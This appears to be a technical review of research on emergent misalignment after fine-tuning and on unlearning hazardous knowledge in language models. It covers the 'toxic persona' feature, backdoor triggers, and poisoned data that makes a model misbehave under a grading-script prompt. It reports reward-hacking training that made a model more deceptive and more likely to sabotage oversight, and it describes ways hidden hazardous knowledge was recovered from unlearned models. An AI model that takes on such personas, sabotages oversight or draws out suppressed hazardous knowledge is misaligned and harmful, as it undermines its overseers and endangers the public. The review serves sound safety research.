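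The effect did not depend on weakening earlier safety training. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect also occurred in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify and probably uses something already in the model.

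The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared the activity of its features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than a tenth of the answers became incoherent. The ten features that caused the most misalignment in the original model also reduced it in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

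In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Making such a character more active raises the probability of bad car advice, which lowers the training error, but the same character also recommends robbing banks.

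The ten features varied in the behaviour they produced. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Broad misalignment is therefore at least partly a collection of behaviours, and a study that reports a single rate for it may miss a change from one behaviour to another.

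Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining.

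Another way to look for a shared cause is to transfer an ablation between models. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction from the activations of one fine-tuned model and ablated it in others fine-tuned on different data. Misaligned behaviour fell in those models too. If each dataset had created its own mechanism for misbehaviour, ablating a direction from one model should have had little effect in another. The direction may represent more than misalignment, however. As with refusal, it could also be a common output that several mechanisms affect. The usual controls apply, including ablating other directions that distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original.

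### How stable the effect is

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar number of correct answers about health reduced misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Broad misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code can therefore change separately.

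*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to check such quick recoveries, because it traced most of an apparent one to a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. A few good examples had seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. When the lengths were equal and the meaning unchanged, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and finds only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of it.

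That doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which involved a different model and different data. Answer length alone would also not easily explain the comparison of correct and wrong advice, which used three random seeds for each dataset, unless wrong answers were consistently longer or shorter. But length can differ between two datasets without anyone intending it, and an experimenter can measure it in minutes.

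### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad advice only about cars. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) argued that this narrow change is harder to induce than broad misalignment. The persona account suggests that this is because the model already has the machinery for a bad character, which a small change can activate, while a character who is bad only about cars would have to be built.

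A small calculation illustrates the point. Suppose that training has to raise the score of a bad answer by 4, and that two changes to the weights can help. Each unit of change $a$, which makes the bad character more active everywhere, raises the score by 2. Each unit of change $b$, which affects only questions about cars, raises it by 1. Many combinations satisfy

$$2a + b = 4,$$

but gradient descent starting from no change reaches the smallest one, $a = 1.6$ and $b = 0.8$. The broad change then supplies 3.2 of the 4 points, although the data never asked for anything outside cars. The purely narrow solution, $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, fits the data just as well but requires a change more than twice as large. Real training is far more complicated, but the example shows how a model can generalise broadly without any example that rewards it for doing so.

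If the narrow solution is merely harder to reach, a different training schedule might find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several schedules on one narrow dataset in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). None produced a strong run that learned the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions. This fits the argument, but a search on one dataset can't rule out a schedule that would work.

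The side effects were also partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how misalignment would vary between those questions afterward. Even activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, were enough to make this prediction. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. The entanglement seems to exist, at least partly, before the training that reveals it. An experimenter could use this to choose in advance which side effects to test for.

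### Removing a concept during training

If training causes broad misalignment by making a bad character more active, removing the character's direction during training might prevent the misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed a method of this kind, concept ablation fine-tuning. The experimenter first finds directions in the model's activations for concepts that the fine-tuned model shouldn't rely on, then ablates these directions every time the model processes an example during fine-tuning. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

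The reason this might work lies in the gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the model. Let $x$ be an activation, $x'$ the same activation after zero ablation of an unwanted direction $r$ of length 1, and $L$ the training loss. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x'$, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = g - (r \cdot g)\, r,$$

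which has no component along $r$. Strengthening the bad character along this direction no longer lowers the training loss, so training has to find some other way to fit the examples. Ablating the direction after ordinary training is different, because by then the model may have come to depend on it.

Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method greatly reduced emergent misalignment without any change to the training data. Because the two training runs use the same examples and differ only in whether the model can use the chosen concepts, a fall in misalignment is evidence that emergent misalignment normally depends on those concepts. Ablating random directions, or features equally active on the training data, would be a suitable control.

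The method can fail in several ways. The experimenter has to know which concepts to remove, and there may be many, given the ten features found in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that these features resemble each other more than random ones do but are not equivalent, so if only the toxic persona were removed, training could still rely on sarcasm. The gradient argument also applies only to the layers where the ablation takes place. The earlier weights still change for other reasons, so they may come to write along $r$ by accident, which becomes visible only when the ablation stops.

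*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method had limited success on a different problem, the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Those traces reflect a subject that every training example shares, such as baking cakes, and a model may have many ways to represent that subject. Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of data can change, so it doesn't require finding a concept's direction first.

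### What fine-tuning reuses and what it leaves behind

The research on emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning often works by using what pretraining has already built. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap likewise reported that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. Some models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up a preference from data that seemed unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap also report that comparing neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the fine-tuned models.

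If fine-tuning strengthens existing neurons instead of giving each new behaviour its own, it changes every behaviour that those neurons support. This would explain many side effects. For example, training that makes the "John" neuron more active in answers about password-cracking software may also affect answers about the Bible.

Reuse would also help with interpretation, since a researcher could keep the base model's neuron labels. But fine-tuning may sometimes change what a part represents, and its old label could then be wrong. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as repurposing representations. It is therefore safer to recheck the labels of the most important neurons on the fine-tuned model.

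Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the training data. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they amplified these averages and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

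They gave the results from 33 fine-tuned models to an automated investigator, itself a language model, which had to work out what each model had learned. With these results and five test prompts, it identified at least the broad subject for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

To find out what the difference does, Minder and colleagues used an ablation that combines two stages of training. If $P$ projects onto the average difference, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation $h^{\text{ft}}$ with

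$$P h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h^{\text{ft}},$$

where $h^{\text{base}}$ is the activation before fine-tuning. This undoes fine-tuning along one direction and leaves the rest of its effect in place. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, which suggests that the direction was a form of overfitting to a constant theme in the training data. The third, a Gemma model, did slightly worse on web text, but about equally so with control directions.

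Minder and colleagues used the difference between the model's activations at two random positions in a text as a control, because random vectors would have been too weak. These controls had almost no effect in the other two models, so the damage to predictions of the fine-tuning data was specific to the trained direction.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents was enough to make them much weaker, and with equal numbers the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. In some models, the web text also made the fine-tuning less effective at teaching what was intended. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

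This last result limits what researchers can learn from narrow fine-tuning. In many studies of safety properties, researchers train a model on a narrow dataset to give it a known flaw, so that they can check whether a method finds it. Such a flaw may be easier to find and isolate than one that develops during broad training, so researchers should also test their methods on models whose training mixed in unrelated data.

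### Attributing an effect to a stage of training

A developer may see that a model refuses less after three stages of training and want to know which stage is responsible. Comparing the versions saved after each stage can show when the change happened. Feng and colleagues used this method to find that, after reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 more often stated awareness of being tested. The comparison can't show what caused the change, because consecutive stages usually differ in data, training method and length at once.

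Matched checkpoints provide a better comparison. The experimenter takes one saved version of the model and trains two copies from it, with the same number of steps, the same settings and answers of similar length, changing only the factor of interest. Suppose that a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and that it refuses 80 per cent after training on insurance claims. If a second copy, trained for equally long on neutral text, refuses 84 per cent, then

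$$\underbrace{80 - 95}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{84 - 95}_{\text{any further training}} + \underbrace{80 - 84}_{\text{insurance claims}} .$$

Only 4 of the 15 lost points come from the content of the insurance data. Someone who compared only the models before and after fine-tuning would have attributed all 15 to that content.

Each training run also varies by chance, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. Suppose that three runs on insurance claims give refusal rates of 76, 80 and 84 per cent, and three on neutral text give 82, 84 and 86. The averages still differ by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is

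$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{3} + \frac{2^2}{3}} \approx 2.6,$$

so chance could easily account for it. Testing each model on thousands more requests would not help much, since the uncertainty comes from the training runs. The experimenter needs more seeds.

An experimenter can find out which part of a dataset matters by removing one part at a time and retraining, or by changing the proportions. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the mixture. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5 per cent bad data in either subject, while the misalignment score was still zero. An internal measure can therefore detect a change before a behavioural test does, though the researchers chose this feature because they already knew what to look for.

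A score of zero may also mean that the test covers the wrong behaviour. Training a model to cheat on real programming problems produced no broad misalignment on the 44 questions, but it made the model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The choice of tests for neighbouring behaviours matters as much after fine-tuning as after an ablation.

Testing the parts of a dataset separately can also fail because the parts may interact. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Each example came with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 7 per cent of the time, no more often than before this training. When they added clean examples with an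 ordinary prompt, so that only 20 per cent of the data showed cheating, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16 per cent, while the rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change.

Their explanation is that the cheating examples alone leave the cause of the bad behaviour ambiguous, because the programming task and the unusual prompt always appear together. Training then tends to associate the behaviour with the task. The clean examples show the same kind of task without the behaviour, so the unusual prompt becomes the better predictor, and the model learns to misbehave whenever it appears.

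An auditor who tested the cheating data alone would have found no effect and called it safe. Removing either part from the full mixture would have shown that both were involved, provided the auditor used the prompt that triggers the behaviour. As with backup heads, the experimenter needs to test all four combinations (training on neither part, on each part alone, and on both). Running several seeds for each takes a lot of compute for a large model, so it makes sense to start with the parts that share a format or a subject.

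## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed cleanly

Fine-tuning disturbs neighbouring behaviour partly because ordinary training lets all subjects share the same weights. This sharing also makes it hard to delete a subject from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. A developer can instead plan for unlearning before training, so that the unwanted knowledge collects in weights that are easy to remove later.

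Unlearning experiments use a forget set, which is text containing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining without that text would achieve this, but Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) note in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that retraining is usually infeasible.

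### Three methods for a finished model

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tests three common methods. In the formulas below, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\theta_0$ is their values before unlearning, and CE is the average prediction error on a set of text.

Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to lower

$$\mathrm{CE}(\theta; \text{retain}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}_w(\theta; \text{forget}).$$

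The minus sign reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it, while the first term preserves performance on other data. The subscript $w$ means that each token's error is weighted by $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, as in this experiment, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.5. Training therefore gives more weight to what the model knows best and less to worsening predictions that are already bad.

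Weight divergence regularisation doesn't use the forget set at all. It lowers

$$\mathrm{CE}(\theta; \text{retain}) - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. The second term rewards the model for moving its weights away from their old values, and only knowledge that helps with the retain set has any protection. If the retain set contained no Portuguese, for example, the model might lose its Portuguese along with the target.

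RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes activations instead of predictions. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, the method lowers a quantity of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ and $\beta$ are fixed numbers. On forget text, later layers then receive something close to a meaningless vector, and on retain text they receive roughly what they did before. Wybitul and colleagues applied this at layer 7 and let training change only the MLP weights of layers 5 to 7. A model could satisfy this objective by recognising the forbidden subject and scrambling its own activations, without losing any of the knowledge stored in other layers.

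### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A low score after unlearning, like a low score from a password-locked model, can mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it is hidden. Experimenters usually check with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on some of the forget set and count the steps it takes to recover the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearning failed after a few steps of this training.

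In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering knowledge from relearning it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about others that couldn't be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so the models must still have had most of them.

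Supposedly forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, found that models that had passed the standard tests could fail when the researchers reworded questions or used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered such facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests, though typical recovery may be much lower. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) also tried questions in several languages and concluded that good results on plainly worded questions don't show that a model can resist deliberate attempts at recovery.

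A forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether such models have simply learned to refuse. It examined models that had unlearned hazardous biology by six methods, and could extract a clean refusal direction from only one of them. Ablating that direction lowered the model's refusal rate from 98 per cent to zero. Something other than refusal must account for the low scores of the other models.

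In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap used neurons to look for that mechanism. They examined published models that had unlearned the material behind WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网, some models scored close to 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 凤凰网 reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

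They found two main ways unlearning hid the answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that had looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. The RMU objective would reward this mechanism, although other objectives may produce it too.

Other methods, including plain gradient ascent, suppress the right answer near the output, after it seems to have formed in the middle layers. Certain neurons that had been active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, but in several models, restoring a few dozen to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers top-ranked again.

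The most convincing evidence that the models kept the knowledge comes from an ablation. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a single direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. As in the harm-pressure experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, making the same change on every question can't supply the answers, so the models must have still had them.

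In the ranking test, a right answer may come first only because it is better worded than the wrong ones. Testing a model that was never trained on text about cybersecurity would show how often this happens. The other nine models may still contain the knowledge in a form that the test doesn't detect.

How much it matters that knowledge is hidden rather than removed depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block hostile fine-tuning, but clever prompts might still draw out the knowledge. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to try to recover it.

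### Gradient routing

When a model trains on a text, the forward pass computes its predictions and the backward pass computes the gradients used to update its weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling the backward pass according to the subject of the text. For example, the whole network still helps to predict a text about viruses, but setting some gradients to zero ensures that only chosen parts learn from it.

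In one gradient routing experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model so that whenever the next token was "California", only the first coordinate of the residual stream received a gradient in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate were forms of "California". "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" came next, and "Sacramento" was also among the top ten or so, although the researchers had not routed gradients for any of these other words.

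Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Routing a few labeled examples to one part of the network creates features there that also help predict related unlabeled text. Because those features already reduce the error on that text, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network. If this is right, a developer doesn't need to label every dangerous document.

One way to remove knowledge is to add new neurons to some layers, route what the model learns from the unwanted material to them throughout training, and delete them at the end. A short round of training on ordinary text then repairs the damage from the deletion. The first test used a small model trained on children's stories, and the aim was to remove what it learned from the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did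 when only some of the fifth were labelled, but leaving them out was the most robust to retraining when all were labelled. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when it was applied to more text.

An alternative method in the same experiment gave forest stories and other stories separate blocks of neurons, with only one block active at a time. It failed whenever any labels were missing, because the block for other stories learned from the unlabelled forest stories. Absorption therefore seems to require that the routed neurons also help predict unlabelled text.

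The result was less clean in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the ablation alone was not specific to virology. A difference appeared only after they repaired the model on web text and then retrained it on two virology documents, when the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the virology loss hardly changed it, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

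### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the procedure so that the model is trained to work without the part that will be removed. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. The rest of the procedure depends on how the text is labeled.

| Training text | Part of the model that predicts it | Weights that change |
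|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All of it | Only those reserved for biology |
| Labelled as something else | All except the biology part, which is set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All |

After training, the experimenter permanently sets the biology weights to zero. The model needs no repair afterwards, because during training it already ran with those weights at zero on every text labelled as a topic other than biology.

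The method also differs from the earlier version in what it masks. Cloud and colleagues masked gradients at the activations, which changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and lets some of the unwanted text alter weights outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues computed all the gradients normally, then discarded those for the weights they wanted to protect.

To test the effect of missing labels, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model without its reserved part knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio leakage:

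$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007 .$$

If a developer filters the training data instead, the model learns at the full rate from any Spanish text the filter misses, so the leakage is 1. With masking, leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Absorption is a likely explanation, because when the researchers ran Spanish text through a trained model without masking, the gradients mostly changed the reserved weights.

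Missing labels are a serious problem for filters. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but more than half of the text it flags is harmless, and filtering with it would discard over 8 per cent of the training data.

The main experiment compared masking to two data filters on English Wikipedia, using models with 254 million parameters. The weak filter removed only articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a good deal of biology. At any level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did, but it needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

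The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other text until it did as well on biology as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The masked model was slightly worse overall, which might have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this by stopping the filtered models early, the masked model relearned at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. So masking is roughly as robust as a filter, and both are far more robust than RMU. All these results are based on prediction error, since such small models can't answer the WMDP questions well enough to be worth testing.

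### Larger models and finer divisions

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to larger models. It gives each dangerous subject its own module of extra neurons, and lets text on that subject change the general weights only some of the time. In a model with 800 million parameters, the team built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the removal survived hostile fine-tuning. When MaxEnt, a method applied after training, was used instead, the model recovered almost all of the removed knowledge under hostile fine-tuning.

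With half of the labels missing, the modules isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did. But Roland and colleagues removed those labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document. The pattern also held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject, although they still knew more about it than small models did. Nobody has shown how to turn such a model into a chat assistant, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

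Ghosal and colleagues divided knowledge by source instead of subject. They trained a model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with 500 shared neurons in each layer and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a fixed random set of 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared neurons are active while the model processes the article. A fact that appears in one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons, where few other texts interfere with it, while facts that appear in many articles are stored in the shared neurons.

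Turning off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and left facts shared with other articles almost unchanged. Retraining without the article had a similar effect. Two gradient methods applied after training, one of them plain gradient ascent, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

### A controlled test of entanglement

The results so far suggest that knowledge is easier to remove when it shares less structure with the rest of the model, but they don't prove it, because the methods compared differ in many other ways. Wybitul and colleagues tested the idea directly by applying the same unlearning methods and data to models that differ in how entangled biology is with everything else.

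They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using ordinary training first and selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. They put the masking at the end because absorption might otherwise have separated biology thoroughly even at a low percentage. They used masking only to vary the separation and never removed the reserved weights. They gave the unlearning methods no information about how the models had been trained.

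To check that the separation varied, Wybitul and colleagues ran articles through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each article, which gives a cloud of points for each subject. On all three measures of the distance between clouds, biology moved away from other subjects as masking increased, with the largest step between 40 and 60 per cent. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine, also moved away from the remaining ones, but only a quarter to a third as much. Articles on medicine contain some biology, so absorption probably affected them too.

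Each unlearning method has settings that trade forgetting against damage to other knowledge. For every model, the researchers tried several settings and found the least damage at each level of forgetting. The table compares the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Each ratio is the damage to the model without masking divided by the damage to one of the most separated models.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
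|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Same order, small differences |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The effect is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the six models fall into the same two groups as on the measures of separation, one with up to 40 per cent masking and the other with 60 per cent or more. For weight divergence regularisation, the models' error ranges overlap. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence regularisation, so a ratio of 4 is a small absolute difference. The model with 20 per cent masking also broke the pattern for RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

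Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure changed entanglement but may have changed other things as well. One obvious candidate is concentration. Masking pushes biology knowledge into a single head and 64 neurons per layer, and an unlearning method may do less damage because it has fewer weights to change. An experimenter could test this by varying the size of the reserved part while keeping the measures of separation equal. If the damage increased with the size, concentration would be the better explanation.

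The results could also be due to chance, because the researchers repeated each unlearning run with five seeds but pretrained only one model at each level of masking. Even so, the effect went in the same direction for three very different methods, which is the best evidence yet that entanglement causes some of the collateral damage in unlearning. Fu and colleagues' uneven results in *SCALPEL* would make sense if some abilities are more entangled than others.

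### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is

A developer who hasn't trained a model to store knowledge in a known place can try to find where it is stored and change only those weights. Early evidence for this approach was discouraging. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies by Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025), which found that the success of editing or unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that a localisation method had picked out.

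Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argued that how well unlearning works depends on the method used to locate the components to edit. A model recalls a fact in stages. For a question about an athlete's sport, some MLP layers first look up facts about the athlete, and later components extract the sport and pass it to the output. Methods that trace which components affect the output tend to find the extraction stage. Blocking that stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, where other components may still extract it for a different kind of question. Guo and colleagues therefore edited the lookup stage, and found that the unlearning was more robust to new question formats and to relearning.

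Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit may mean either that location doesn't matter or that the method found the wrong location. Boglioni and colleagues removed this uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They continued the pretraining of two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 fictional people in six groups. Training on text about a group could change only the random 5 per cent of eligible weights assigned to that group, while training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

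Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks recovered the details. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the right weights, it erased the details and resisted those attacks. Choosing the right weights can therefore matter a great deal, and the earlier methods may have failed because they changed the wrong ones. However, these models were built to store the details in particular weights. In an ordinary model, the same fact may be spread across weights that thousands of other facts also use.

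Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons suggests how widely a fact can be spread across a model. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact, 凤凰网 reports. When they intervened on the neurons linked to the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Apparently it still had related information, such as that the author was a famous Latin American writer, and this was enough to produce a plausible name.

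### When wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap

Good guesses are a more serious problem with dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter that removes only texts about weapons may leave enough general biology for the model to work out the rest, while a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology.

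Biology and weapons knowledge may share neurons, and the experiment with six models shows that training can reduce this overlap. But they also share content. A technique for growing a virus is the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon, so no arrangement of weights can remove it for one purpose and keep it for the other. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another that depends on it, and claim only that routing could reduce the harm.

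In the Wikipedia experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, some facts appeared in only one article, yet a model retrained without that article could still predict them, presumably from related articles. Turning off the article's neurons didn't remove these facts either. By the usual definition, this is a success because the result matches a model that never read the article. But neither method would be enough for a developer who needed to remove such a fact because it was dangerous.

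When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, a developer can still decide which users get access to them. Roland and colleagues propose keeping the virology module for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and removing it for everyone else. Their four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, and virology worked as well with all four switched on as it did alone. Ordinary doctors and students would still lose any useful knowledge in the module, so where developers draw the line between virology and general medicine matters as much as the method of removal.

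A user can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are, because removal takes away the model's knowledge of biology but not its general ability to read and reason about a text. They therefore recommend using their method alongside other safeguards.
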